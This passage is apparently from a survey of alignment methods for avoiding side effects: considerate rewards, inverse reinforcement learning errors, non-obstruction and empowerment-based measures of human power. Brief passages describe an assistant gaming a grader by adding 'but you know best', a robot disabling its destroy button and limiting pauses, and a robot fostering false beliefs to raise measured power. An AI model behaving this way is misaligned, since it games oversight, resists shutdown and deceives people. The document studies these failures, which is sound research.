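Sharma and colleagues tested whether ordinary training already discourages disempowering replies. Developers often train a *preference model* to predict which replies people prefer, then use its scores to reward the assistant. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and let a standard preference model choose among them. The replies it chose were disempowering about as often as the full set. They concluded that preference models may need to include empowerment explicitly,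 but didn't train one that did.

They also found that the grader used to identify disempowering replies sometimes gave identical advice different grades because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". If a developer used this grader as a penalty, an assistant could learn to add the phrase while still making the user's decisions.

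## Wrong estimates of others' values and goals nobody listed

Computing a considerate reward requires a numerical estimate of someone's loss before it happens. Suppose a garden robot has finished with a drill. Hanging it back on its hook lowers the robot's own reward by 3. If the owner needs the drill and it isn't there, she loses 20. With equal caring coefficients and no discounting, the robot returns the drill only if it estimates that the probability she needs it is above 0.15, because 20 × 0.15 = 3.

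If the true chance is 0.4 but the robot's estimate is 0.1, the robot expects her to lose only 2, so it keeps the drill. It saves 3, and she loses 8 on average. An error does harm only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of 0.15:

| Robot's estimate | True chance | What the robot does | Combined loss compared with the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | keeps the drill | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | returns the drill | 0 |
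| 0.4 | 0.05 | returns the drill | 2 |

Overestimating her need wastes at most 3, while underestimating it can waste up to 17. Naiff and Goel likewise regard overestimating impact as the safer error, although it makes an agent less useful. Overestimating is less clearly safer when two people need the same drill, because an agent that overestimates one person's need can deprive the other of the drill.

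A larger caring coefficient α₂ can make up for an underestimate. The robot returns the drill when its estimate is above 0.15/α₂, so with an estimate of 0.1, any α₂ above 1.5 is enough. But the same coefficient applies to every other loss, including those the robot has estimated correctly. At α₂ = 4, it would give up 3 to prevent an expected loss of 0.8.

The worst-case rule ignores how probable each value function is, unless the probability is zero. Suppose the robot's list has one value function for an owner who needs the drill and one for an owner who doesn't. The lowest value is −20 if the robot keeps the drill and 0 if the robot returns it. The robot therefore returns the drill even if it estimates only a one-in-a-million chance that the owner needs it. If it estimates the chance at exactly zero, the rule excludes that owner's value function, and the robot keeps the drill.

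The rule can also fail because of another person on the list. If a neighbour's value is −50 whatever the robot does, the lowest value stays at −50, and the robot has no reason to return the drill. Alamdari and colleagues warn that agents' rewards may have very different scales, which makes this failure more likely. Comparing each person's value with their own starting point would avoid the problem.

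### Five kinds of error

The robot can know the chance of need exactly and still misjudge the loss. Each of these examples changes one thing about the drill.

- **Wrong probability:** the robot underestimates how likely the owner is to need the drill.
- **Wrong abilities:** the robot thinks she can borrow another drill next door, so that she would lose only 2. In fact, the neighbour has moved away. The allergy and salt kitchens had errors of this kind.
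- **Wrong behaviour:** the robot drops the drill behind the mower, at a cost of 1, because it expects her to search the whole shed. She checks only the hook. The kitchen robot that assumed the cook could see everything made a similar mistake.
- **A missing goal:** the owner uses the drill's battery to run a lamp during power cuts, but nobody listed this. The robot gives the goal a probability of zero, and may drain the battery while doing something that is on the list.
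- **A badly learned value function:** a neural network has wrongly learned that she is better off when the hook is empty.

| Error | Larger caring coefficient | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong probability, above zero | helps | helps |
| Wrong abilities | helps if large enough | helps only if the list includes someone who can't borrow a drill |
| Wrong behaviour | no help if the robot expects no loss | helps only if the list includes someone who checks only the hook |
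| Missing goal | no help | no help |
| Badly learned value function | makes the error worse | no help if every listed function has the same error |

If the robot is wrong about others' abilities but uses the true 0.4 chance that the drill will be needed, it expects a loss of 0.8 and returns the drill only if α₂ is above 3.75. No α₂ is large enough when the goal is missing from the robot's list, because the robot then expects a loss of zero.

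### Watching, simulating and asking

A robot could estimate the chance that the owner will need the drill on a given day by counting the days she uses it. If the true chance is 0.4 a day, there is an 8% chance that she won't use it in the first five days, and a simple count then gives an estimate of zero. A common correction adds one imaginary day with use and one without. This raises the estimate to 1/7, or about 0.14, which is still too low for the robot to return the drill. The robot would need to see 19 consecutive days without use to be 95% confident that the chance is below 0.15.

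The robot's own actions can also bias the count. While the robot has the drill, the owner can't use it, so every day adds to the robot's evidence that she doesn't need it. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses a related problem, in which an agent chooses between an honest action and an alternative. An agent with a correct model settles on whichever has the higher expected payoff, but one with a misspecified model can settle on either, and the results of its own actions never correct the model.

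How much a single action shows about a person's goal depends on what she would have done if she had wanted something else. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this dependence in *assistance games*, where a robot helps a person achieve an objective that only the person knows. Suppose the robot starts with an estimate of 0.4 that the owner needs the drill, then sees her walk past the shed. If she always fetches the drill when she needs it, the estimate should fall to 0. If she forgets half the time, it should fall only to 0.25, and the robot should still return the drill.

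Using simulated people, like the cooks in the kitchen experiments, avoids the wait, but a simulation can't reveal habits or needs that its designers left out.

Asking the owner first often gives the lowest expected loss. If the robot estimates a 0.1 chance that she needs the drill, keeping it has an expected loss of 2. Asking, and returning the drill only if she says she needs it, has an expected loss of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, plus any loss from the question itself. The robot should therefore ask if the question adds a loss of less than 1.7. Asking also protects her from the robot's bad estimate. At the true chance of 0.4, the expected loss is 1.2 plus the loss from the question, instead of 8. But a robot that is certain she doesn't need the drill has no reason to ask, and some of the people it affects may be absent or may not know what they will need.

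### Why behaviour alone doesn't determine what someone wants

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain a person's actions. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it alongside stated preferences. When the only evidence is behaviour, more than one reward function can fit because, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, two different reward functions can have exactly the same optimal policy. For example, someone who always picks the drill over the hammer may value it twice as much or a hundred times as much.

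People also make mistakes, which makes the problem harder. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function R combined with a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the result, the policy p(R). Suppose the owner uses the drill every Saturday. At least three explanations fit:

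1. She wants to use the drill and chooses well.
2. She wants to avoid using it and always chooses the worst action for her goal.
3. She wants nothing in particular and follows a fixed routine.

The robot should return the drill in the first case, hide it in the second, and do whatever is easiest in the third. Watching her for longer won't help the robot work out which case it is in, because all three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation.

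Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer can choose the planner freely. They also argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. The simplest explanations include useless ones, such as the fixed routine, and reversing both the planner and the reward function adds very little complexity. An observer therefore needs *normative assumptions* about how people's behaviour relates to what they want. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. Assuming that the owner doesn't systematically defeat her own aims would rule out the second explanation.

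Even a good assumption is only approximately true. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied how much this matters for the usual models of behaviour. In the *Boltzmann-rational* model, a person chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to

exp( κ · Q∗(s, a) )

so better actions are more likely, and a larger κ means fewer mistakes. Skalse and Abate measured errors on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, the inferred reward function ranks all policies in the same order as the true one, and at 0.5 the two are nearly unrelated.

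They proved that even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor removes any guarantee of staying below 0.5. For example, suppose a visit to a workshop gives its owner a reward of −90 at the start and 100 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the visit is worth 0 to her, and with 0.91 it is worth 1. Multiplying both rewards by 1,000 leaves the first value at 0 but raises the second to 1,000. An observer who assumes 0.9 and sees that the owner doesn't care about visits can't rule out the larger rewards. If a robot then uses those rewards with a discount factor of 0.91, it will treat a visit as very important to her.

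Misjudging what a person can do can also lead to wrong conclusions about what she wants. A cook who can't reach the eggs never makes an omelette. An observer who thinks she can reach them may conclude that she doesn't like omelettes, and a robot that relies on this conclusion has less reason to bring the eggs down.

A small error in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. Someone who picks tea 50.1% of the time has the opposite preference from someone who picks it 49.9% of the time. This matters less for a considerate reward, because a person who is nearly indifferent loses little if the inference is wrong.

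Errors in κ are harmless on Skalse and Abate's scale, but they matter for the robot with the drill. If the observer's κ is ten times too high, all the inferred rewards are ten times too small. They still rank policies correctly, but the owner's loss of 20 becomes 2. Returning the drill lowers the robot's reward by 3, so the robot keeps the drill even when it is certain that she needs it.

These proofs describe the worst case, not the typical one. Skalse and Abate suggest that designers might avoid some of the problems by excluding implausible reward functions, provided they don't also exclude the true one.

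### When small errors cause large losses

A considerate reward can tolerate a value function that is slightly wrong everywhere. If the estimated value of every final state is within e of the truth, the robot's choice is at most 2α₂e worse than the best one. But that accuracy is hard to achieve for every state the robot might choose, including states nobody has seen.

The robot's search for the best state makes estimation errors more harmful. Suppose 100 final states are equally good for the owner, and a network's estimates of their value have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The state with the highest estimate will seem about 2.5 better than it is. If the robot weights the owner's value and its own reward equally, it would give up as much as 2.5 of its own reward without benefiting the owner.

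Nayebi proves an upper limit on safety violations in the five-reward design. The limit grows in proportion to the largest error in the learned rewards and shrinks as the designer widens the safety margins. This is reassuring only if the largest error is small, and Skalse and Abate's results suggest that inverse reinforcement learning can't guarantee that.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a simple example in which even slightly mixing up what people value as a means with what they value as an end leads to severe misalignment. The owner, for instance, likes having a charged drill on the hook because she can then mend the gate. If a learning algorithm treats the drill on the hook as rewarding in itself, a robot may keep it there even when she wants to take it down. A considerate reward that adds a share of others' rewards at every step is more vulnerable to this confusion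 than one given once at the end, because the first should count only ends, while the second has to include the value of what the final state will lead to.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that screening value functions against a description of human values lets some catastrophic ones through if the description has any nontrivial error. The theorem doesn't show how likely an agent is to learn one of these functions. A second theorem allows more error when people regard more states as perfect.

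No experiment seems to have tested how a considerate reward performs as the errors in its value functions grow. The kitchen tests with a cook who couldn't see inside the cupboards come closest.

### Giving every goal the same weight

A designer who distrusts forecasts could give every possible goal the same probability, so that no listed goal has a probability of zero. But most goals that a robot can describe matter to nobody. If each of 30 leaves on a lawn can be in one of two places, there are more than a billion possible arrangements, and hardly anyone wants any particular one. Adding a drill that is either on its hook or missing only doubles the number of arrangements.

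Suppose the robot's list has 1,000 equally likely goals, and blocking any of them counts as a loss of 20. One goal needs the drill, and most of the others concern the exact positions of pebbles and leaves. Keeping the drill now has an expected loss of 0.02, so the robot returns it only if α₂ is above 150. With α₂ that high, the robot will also give up 3 to keep any single pebble in its place.

Using complete states as goals doesn't help. As in the room with ten vases, the first permanent change lowers the robot's reward by half of β, the weight on the auxiliary reward, and each later change lowers it by half as much as the one before. After the robot has permanently bent ten blades of grass, breaking the drill lowers its reward by only β/2,048.

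For the penalty for breaking the drill to exceed 3, β would have to be above 6,144, but then the penalty for bending the first blade would exceed 3,000 and the robot would never cross the lawn. Naiff and Goel describe setting such a weight cautiously, by starting high and lowering it until the agent completes its task. They warn that there may be no range that is both safe and useful, and here there isn't one. If the task is worth 100, the robot starts work only once β has fallen to about 100, and the penalty for breaking the drill is then only about 0.05.

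The result also depends on how finely the robot describes the world. If a better camera lets it distinguish 100 positions for everything except the drill, the drill's share of the list of 1,000 goals falls by a factor of about 100, although nobody's wishes have changed. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, reject single states as goals partly because such a list works poorly when the model becomes more detailed. Their measure of human power uses broader events instead and doesn't estimate which goals people actually have.

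The worst-case rule also fails when the list includes every describable goal. Some of those goals are already impossible, such as keeping a leaf where it was yesterday. If every impossible goal has the same lowest value, the worst case never changes, and the robot receives the same auxiliary reward whatever it does.

A shorter list of broad goals would be better, but someone has to decide what belongs on it. Naiff and Goel expect people to agree more about which changes are large than about which are good, so choosing the list may be easier than describing everything people value. A designer could then combine the list with a forecast. For example, if the designer spreads 10% of the probability evenly over 20 broad goals, each gets at least 0.005. That is too little to make the robot return the drill for an unexpected need worth 20, but enough for one worth 1,000.

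### Requiring that no goal in a set becomes harder

Turner proposed a condition, called *non-obstruction*, that needs no probabilities. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals S if, for every goal P in S,

V_P(AI switched on) ≥ V_P(AI switched off)

V_P is how well people would do if they pursued goal P with the abilities they actually have. An AI that meets the condition can't reduce people's average ability to achieve the goals in S, however a designer weights those goals. Assigning the wrong probabilities to these goals therefore does no harm, but the choice of S matters a great deal.

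Here is an invented example with a robot that clears overgrown gardens:

| What the owner might want | Robot off | Robot on |
|---|---|---|
| Mend the gate | 10 | 14 |
| Grow vegetables | 10 | 12 |
| Keep bees | 10 | 4 |
| Keep every leaf where it is | 10 | 0 |

If S contains only goals about the gate and the vegetables, the robot passes, even though it destroys the flowers that bees would need. Adding goals about the bees makes the robot fail, as it should. Adding goals about the leaves makes every robot that moves a leaf fail, so the condition no longer separates good gardeners from bad ones. Turner's extreme example is the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI, which any AI obstructs.

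Even with a sensible set of goals, the condition forbids some good trades. If a robot raised the values of nine goals from 100 to 110 and lowered one from 100 to 99, it would violate the condition. Turner has suggested allowing small losses, for instance by requiring that every goal keep at least 98% of its original value. But these losses can add up. If 50 robots each reduced everyone's abilities by 2% from the level the previous robot left, only about 36% of the original level would remain.

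The condition also relies on a correct view of people's abilities. A robot that replaced its owner's drill with instructions for building a better one would meet the condition if the designer wrongly assumed that she could follow them. Turner intends non-obstruction to explain why people want AI systems they can correct, not as something for an agent to calculate, since nobody can work out what people would do for every goal. If an AI starts doing something unwelcome, being able to correct it protects many possible goals without anyone having to list them.

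### Requirements for use outside a simulator

Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, start from the same difficulty. There are far too many states for anyone to assign each one a value that reflects what people want, and ignoring the rest could be catastrophic. They set three requirements for any method of avoiding side effects:

1. It must offer safety guarantees before the agent first acts in the real world.
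2. It must work when the agent can't see everything and small errors grow quickly.
3. It must still allow actions with a large impact when these are necessary.

They concluded that none of the three methods, relative reachability, AUP and the future-task reward, meets all three requirements. Each method has to learn its values through exploration, which can do damage in the real world, and values learned in a simulator may be wrong elsewhere. AUP came closest to meeting the first requirement because it has mathematical results on how large to make the penalty.

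On the second requirement, all three methods assume that the agent knows the complete state of the world. When the future-task reward uses a baseline, errors in the simulated world where the agent does nothing also keep growing for as long as the agent runs.

Schimpf and Fluri also found that this baseline could cancel the protection, because a future task counts only if it is also possible in the simulated world. They imagine a second AI that would destroy almost everything unless the first one stopped it. In the simulated world, where the first AI does nothing, hardly any task remains possible, so the bonus falls to zero and the first AI is free to do damage of its own. The same can happen on a small scale. If the robot keeps out a visitor who would have broken the owner's drill at noon, it loses no bonus for breaking the drill itself an hour later.

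The third requirement is harder to accept as stated, because much of an impact penalty's purpose is to prevent large effects. An agent that could always tell good large effects from bad ones would hardly need the penalty. One suggestion in the discussion of the critique was that the agent should stop and ask a person before causing a large effect. But almost every decision rules something out, so this would work only if the agent had to ask about few kinds of effect and the person understood the plan well enough to judge it.

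Schimpf and Fluri ran no experiments and didn't assess considerate rewards. The first requirement would be even harder to meet with such rewards, because the robot would need good estimates of what people value before it met them.

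## Measuring human power without guessing anyone's goal

If nobody lists backup power as one of the owner's goals, a robot may drain the battery she needs during a power cut. A designer can avoid listing the owner's goals by having the robot protect her *human power*, which is her ability to achieve a wide range of goals, whichever of them she holds. The oldest measure of human power, empowerment, counts the different outcomes a person's actions can produce, while a newer one counts the goals she could reach.

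### Empowerment in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed *empowerment* in 2005. They treated the world as a communication channel that carries information from a person's actions to later states. Her empowerment is high if someone who saw only the later state could learn a lot about what she did:

E(s) = max [ H(S) − H(S | A) ]

A is her sequence of actions and S is the state a fixed number of steps later. H is *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty about S that remains given her actions. The maximum covers every way she could choose her actions, so the result doesn't depend on how she usually acts.

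Suppose a person stands in front of four doors, each leading to a different room. She can reach any of four rooms, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the doors lead to the same room, her empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If there are only two doors and she ends up in the wrong room 10% of the time, it is 0.53 bits. If she ends up in a random room whichever door she chooses, it is zero.

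### Assistants that increase a person's empowerment

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) added the person's empowerment to an assistant's reward. In one test, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in the middle of a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know which square the person wanted to reach. It estimated empowerment by running 1,000 simulations and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. The alternative was *goal inference*, in which the assistant guesses the goal from the person's moves.

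| Assistant | Goals it considered | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | two, including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Goal inference | two, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference | every square | 50% | 2.3 |
| Empowerment | none | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither moved again. When the blocks trapped the person in a corner instead, goal inference succeeded at least 90% of the time, so its speed advantage would often be worth having there.

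This calculation was too slow for tests with real people, so Du and colleagues replaced it with a rough proxy, the variance of the final states after random actions. They then asked people to land a simulated spacecraft while an assistant adjusted their controls. With the proxy in its reward, the assistant learned to keep the craft stable, and people landed more often.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024) introduced a version for larger environments. Its measure, *effective empowerment*, is how much information a person's current action carries about later states, given how the person actually behaves. One learned model predicts later states from both agents' current actions, and another predicts them without the person's action. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two models' scores for the state that follows, so the reward is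 higher when the person's action had more influence on that state.

They tested it in the cooking game Overcooked, with a simulated cook that imitated recorded play. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the cook's reward | Du's proxy | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
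| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new assistant scored 21–40% more than one that moved at random, while the other methods often scored less. In Coordination Ring, it waited for the cook to put an onion in a pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full.

Myers and colleagues also proved that, with a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a minimum for the average reward a person achieves. The average covers goals spread evenly over every state of the world, so it provides little information about any one person's goals.

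One drawback of effective empowerment is that it ignores options a person never uses, which the original measure counts. If a cook makes pasta every evening and each of her moves is predictable, an observer gains no information from learning what she did. Her effective empowerment is therefore zero, however many dishes she could make. Unlocking a cupboard of new ingredients wouldn't raise it unless she started using them.

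### Coding assistants that stop at decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used the link between predictability and empowerment to train coding assistants. If anyone could predict a programmer's next line, writing it gives her little influence over the finished program. The assistant should therefore write that line and stop where she has a decision to make. They prepared each training example in three steps:

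1. Take a finished program and cut it off at a random point.
2. Use a language model to estimate the probability of the text that actually came next, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time.
3. Keep the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold, and train the assistant to write that much and no more.

Suppose the threshold is 80% and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.6. The first three together have a probability of 0.92, and the fourth brings it down to 0.55, so the assistant learns to stop after three.

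The method needs no ratings from people. The new assistants were trained on programs that a language model wrote when attempting 4,138 contest problems. In a test on 554 other problems, a language model played the programmer, and the new assistants raised its success rate by an average of 192% over a conventionally trained assistant.

Eighteen people then tried two assistants for 15 minutes each. One used the new method, and the other was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

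| | Trained to stop at decisions | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Of the participants, 78% said they preferred the new assistant. They also tended to find its suggestions more relevant, but that difference could be due to chance. The threshold in this study was only about 6%, so the assistant's text was much less predictable than in the simulation. Its suggestions were also about half as long as the other assistant's, and people may simply have liked shorter suggestions. The study measured preference and editing, not whether people could write a wider range of programs.

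Rewarding the agent's own empowerment in the same way has a very different effect. Ellis and colleagues report that Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, found a strong correlation between agents' effective empowerment and their performance on web tasks. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained agents to reach states from which they could carry out many skills, which led to behaviour such as building a house in the survival game Crafter. Gathering resources is harmless in a game with no other players, but AUP tries to discourage it where other people need the same resources.

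### Useless control and swapped options

Empowerment counts the different outcomes a person can bring about, whether or not anyone could want them. Suppose an assistant can give a bedridden man one of two control panels. The first has four buttons, which call a nurse, turn on the heating, raise the bed and dial his daughter. The second sets a lamp to any of 1,024 colours. The first panel gives him 2 bits of empowerment and the second gives him 10, so an assistant that maximises empowerment gives him the second.

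In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that this kind of gap can be arbitrarily large. They also study a measure of how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. This measure can't detect a panel with crossed wires. If the nurse button always turns on the heating, an observer who sees the heating come on can still work out that the man wanted a nurse, even though no nurse comes.

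An agent with a high chance of reaching many goals must have some empowerment, but high empowerment doesn't guarantee a high chance of reaching goals. In random one-step environments, the measures agreed on the best state about half the time.

Empowerment can also stay the same when a person loses something. Suppose a cook can make pasta, soup, salad or an omelette. A robot uses up the eggs and brings rice, so she can now make pasta, soup, salad or risotto. Her empowerment is 2 bits before and after, although she may have wanted the omelette. Krakovna and colleagues warned in 2018 that a penalty on lost empowerment would miss some side effects, and that a reward for empowerment would encourage interference.

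### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham deal with the useless lamp by bringing goals back into the measure, without asking which goal the person has. Their formula for one person's power is

W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over possible goals g, each of which is an event, such as having an omelette on the table by eight. V is the probability that she would achieve g from state s if she tried, given her limited knowledge and skill. If ζ is above 1, a reliable chance counts for more than several doubtful ones. The table uses ζ = 2 and treats every outcome as a separate goal.

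| What she can do | Empowerment | W |
|---|---|---|
| Choose any of four outcomes | 2 | 2 |
| Choose either of two outcomes | 1 | 1 |
| Choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing, because one outcome is certain | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing, because chance picks one of four outcomes | 0 | −2 |

In the third row, she can give each of the four outcomes a probability of one half by choosing the right toss. The sum is 4 × (½)² = 1, and log₂ 1 is 0. With ζ = 1, the sum would be 2 and the tosses would score 1 bit, the same as two certain options.

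The robot assumes that people sometimes act out of habit and otherwise choose better actions more often than worse ones, as in the Boltzmann-rational model. Extra options can reduce a person's power because they make her more likely to choose the wrong one. Heitzig and Potham calculate that she has the most power with about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably she chooses. At β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options, which give her 2.4 bits of power, while 100 options would give her only 1.5 bits.

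With the menu of 19 options, however, she would get what she wanted only 53% of the time. In the formula, the gain in breadth makes up for those mistakes, but I doubt many people would call this menu empowering. With ζ at 10, the robot would offer two options and she would succeed about 95% of the time.

Heitzig and Potham tested the measure in a small grid where a locked door separated a person from part of the room. The robot didn't know where she wanted to go, and every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way.

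### Why the robot makes promises

The robot predicts what a person will do by assuming she expects it to respond to each of her possible actions with whichever action would hurt her goal most, unless it has ruled that action out. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption for the incentive it creates and don't present it as realistic.

In their example, the robot can do task A or task B, and the person wants one of them. The robot can do A immediately, offer two buttons without saying what they do, or label the buttons and commit itself to obeying them. In the table, she always presses the right button if she knows which it is, and ζ is 2.

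| Robot's choice | Chance of A if she wants A | Chance of B if she wants B | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does A immediately | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Offers unlabelled buttons | 50% | 50% | −1 |
| Labels the buttons and commits | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Even if the robot plans a sensible response to each unlabelled button, the human can't use a plan she doesn't know about. As far as she knows, either button could lead to the wrong task, so she picks one at random. The robot therefore does best by committing to one task, without guessing which one she wants. With labelled buttons, the robot would also score more by doing one of the tasks if she pressed the right button less than about 71% of the time.

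The button example doesn't require such pessimism because, as Heitzig and Potham point out, she would also pick at random if she expected the robot to choose randomly between A and B. Pessimism matters for commitments in general, because ruling out an action can never make the worst case worse, but it could make the average worse if the action was helpful. Either way, the promise has to be binding, so the designer needs a mechanism that stops the robot from breaking it.

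### What the 2026 version changes

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive the formula from conditions that a measure of power should meet. For instance, adding an unreachable goal should not change the measure, and power over two independent situations should add up. The only form that meets all the conditions is the logarithm of a sum of powers, with an exponent ζ above 1.

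The condition that forces ζ above 1 is open to dispute. It requires power to rise when some probability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Suppose a violinist has a 90% chance of a teaching job if she tries for one, and a 10% chance of an orchestra place if she tries for that instead. If a robot makes the job certain and the orchestra place impossible, the sum for ζ = 2 rises from 0.82 to 1, so her measured power increases even though she has lost one of her options.

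The new version also makes three changes to the calculation:

- **Delay:** both versions make a goal count for less the longer it takes to reach, but the new one starts discounting from the very first step.
- **A floor at zero:** every state must satisfy at least one listed goal, including the present one, so power can't be negative. If the present state counts as one extra goal and delay is negligible, two sure options now score 1.58 bits and the two coin tosses score 1.
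- **Behaviour:** the designer supplies a model of how people act for each goal, in place of the built-in assumption that they expect the worst.

The robot still has a reason to make promises under the new version. Heitzig and Potham prove that committing itself at the start is at least as good as any alternative if the person is perfectly rational and thinks the robot might do anything it hasn't ruled out.

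Discounting from the first step changes how often the robot asks for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and her discount factor is 0.99. In the 2025 version, the delay counts only if a mistake makes her start again, and the robot asks her to confirm twice. In the new version, the delay always counts, and one confirmation gives her a 96.4% discounted chance of getting what she wants. Two confirmations would give her 95.8% and none would give her 89.1%, so the robot asks once.

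The paper has no experiments with agents, but it works through small cases like this one. In another case, a person has one button that pauses the robot and one that destroys it, and the robot decides which of the two will work. It usually disables the destroy button, because destroying the robot would permanently lower her power. In a numerical example, her power is 100 with the robot's help and 90 while it is paused. The robot leaves the pause button working only if she is likely to press it on fewer than about one step in 11.

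As an approximate rule, the chance of a pause multiplied by the power she loses during one must stay below 1. A robot that gave her ten times as much extra power would therefore tolerate only a tenth as many pauses. This is worrying because people may most need to pause a robot when it is wrong about how much it helps them.

### Maximising power or preventing its loss

The measure can serve as a reward for increasing a person's power or as a penalty for reducing it. The table shows both for the cook, who is sure to be able to make four dishes at the start. The last column counts each lost dish separately, as Klassen and colleagues' planner does.

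| What the robot does | Sure dishes | W | Change in reward for power | Penalty for lost power | Dishes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses up the eggs | 3 | 1.58 | −0.42 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Uses up the eggs and brings rice | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fills the kitchen with machines for four desserts | 8 | 3 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Heitzig and Potham's measure treats all goals alike, so it misses the swap of eggs for rice, just as empowerment does. Only the count of separate losses detects the swap.

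The last row shows how maximising power can push options on people. The robot gains a full bit by installing machines the cook never asked for. A penalty on losses gives the robot no reason to install them, but also no reason to unlock a door for someone who is trapped.

People also give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child, which limits where they can go on holiday. An assistant that maximised their options might get in their way. A loss penalty can cause a similar problem. Suppose the family asks a robot to turn the guest room into a nursery, so they can no longer put up visitors. Whether the robot incurs a penalty depends on the baseline. If the family would have converted the room themselves, the same loss would have occurred had the robot done nothing, so the penalty is zero. If they couldn't have done it without help,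 the robot incurs the full penalty for doing what they asked.

Heitzig and Potham mention a middle course, in which the robot works on its user's task but may take only actions that leave expected long-term human power at least as good as having today's level forever. Using today's level as the baseline causes problems whenever power would have changed anyway. After a flood cuts off a village, perhaps no action is allowed, not even doing nothing. In a village that is about to get a new road, the robot could block the road without breaking the rule, since people would be no worse off than today.

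### What the robot still has to know

These measures replace a forecast of what a person wants with a list of what anyone might want, and the result depends on how the designer divides up that list. Suppose a woman can already achieve eight goals with certainty, and a robot has time either to mend her phone or to bring down a box of eight teas. If the list has one goal for phoning and one for each tea, mending the phone raises her power from 3 bits to 3.17, while bringing the teas raises it to 4. If the list has a single goal for drinking tea, both jobs raise her power equally.

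Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this distortion and suggest making every state of the world model its own goal, so that no separate list is needed. The result then depends on how finely the model divides the world, which was one reason they gave in 2025 for rejecting single states as goals. They also suggest weighting the goals by a learned forecast of what people want. This would bring back some of the errors the measure was meant to avoid, but the robot could still give some weight to goals judged unlikely.

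The behaviour model is at least as demanding. To calculate V for an omelette, the robot has to know what the cook would do if she wanted one, including whether she can reach the eggs and where she would look for them. Watching her make pasta every evening would teach it very little about this. A measure of power requires such predictions for every goal on the list, while a considerate reward requires them for the goals she is likely to have.

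If this model overstates how well people choose, the robot can raise their measured power by giving them options they can't use, and Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce such "wishful thinking". They also expect the robot to mislead people in some cases. For example, two neighbours might share a well peacefully only if each wrongly believes that the other will never take more than half. The robot could increase their measured power by encouraging both false beliefs. Heitzig and Potham suggest a further penalty on the gap between what people believe about each other and how they really behave.

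A person's power can also depend on the robot itself. The elderly man who cancelled his meal deliveries has as many dinners available as before, as long as the robot keeps cooking. Heitzig and Potham propose that the robot assume a small chance of breaking down at every step. It would then have a reason to keep his deliveries going, or to help him learn to cook.

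## Dividing protection among people whose goals conflict

Protecting one person can leave another worse off. Alamdari and colleagues tested this in a small grid that three agents cross one after another, from the same starting corner to the same exit. Each step gives a reward of −1. The shortest path runs through a garden, and its owner loses 20 if anyone walks there.

The acting agent goes first and gives Bob's reward the same weight as its own. The researchers varied only the weight on Alice's.

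| Weight on Alice | What the acting agent does | Bob's path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | walks across the garden | short |
| 1 | walks round the garden | short |
| 10 | builds a fence, with a reward of −50 | longer |

The fence keeps Bob out as well as the acting agent, so protecting Alice's flowers makes Bob's walk longer.

### A weight for each person

The basic considerate reward has one caring coefficient for everybody else. In this version, each person i has a separate coefficient αᵢ. When the acting agent finishes, it receives its task reward plus

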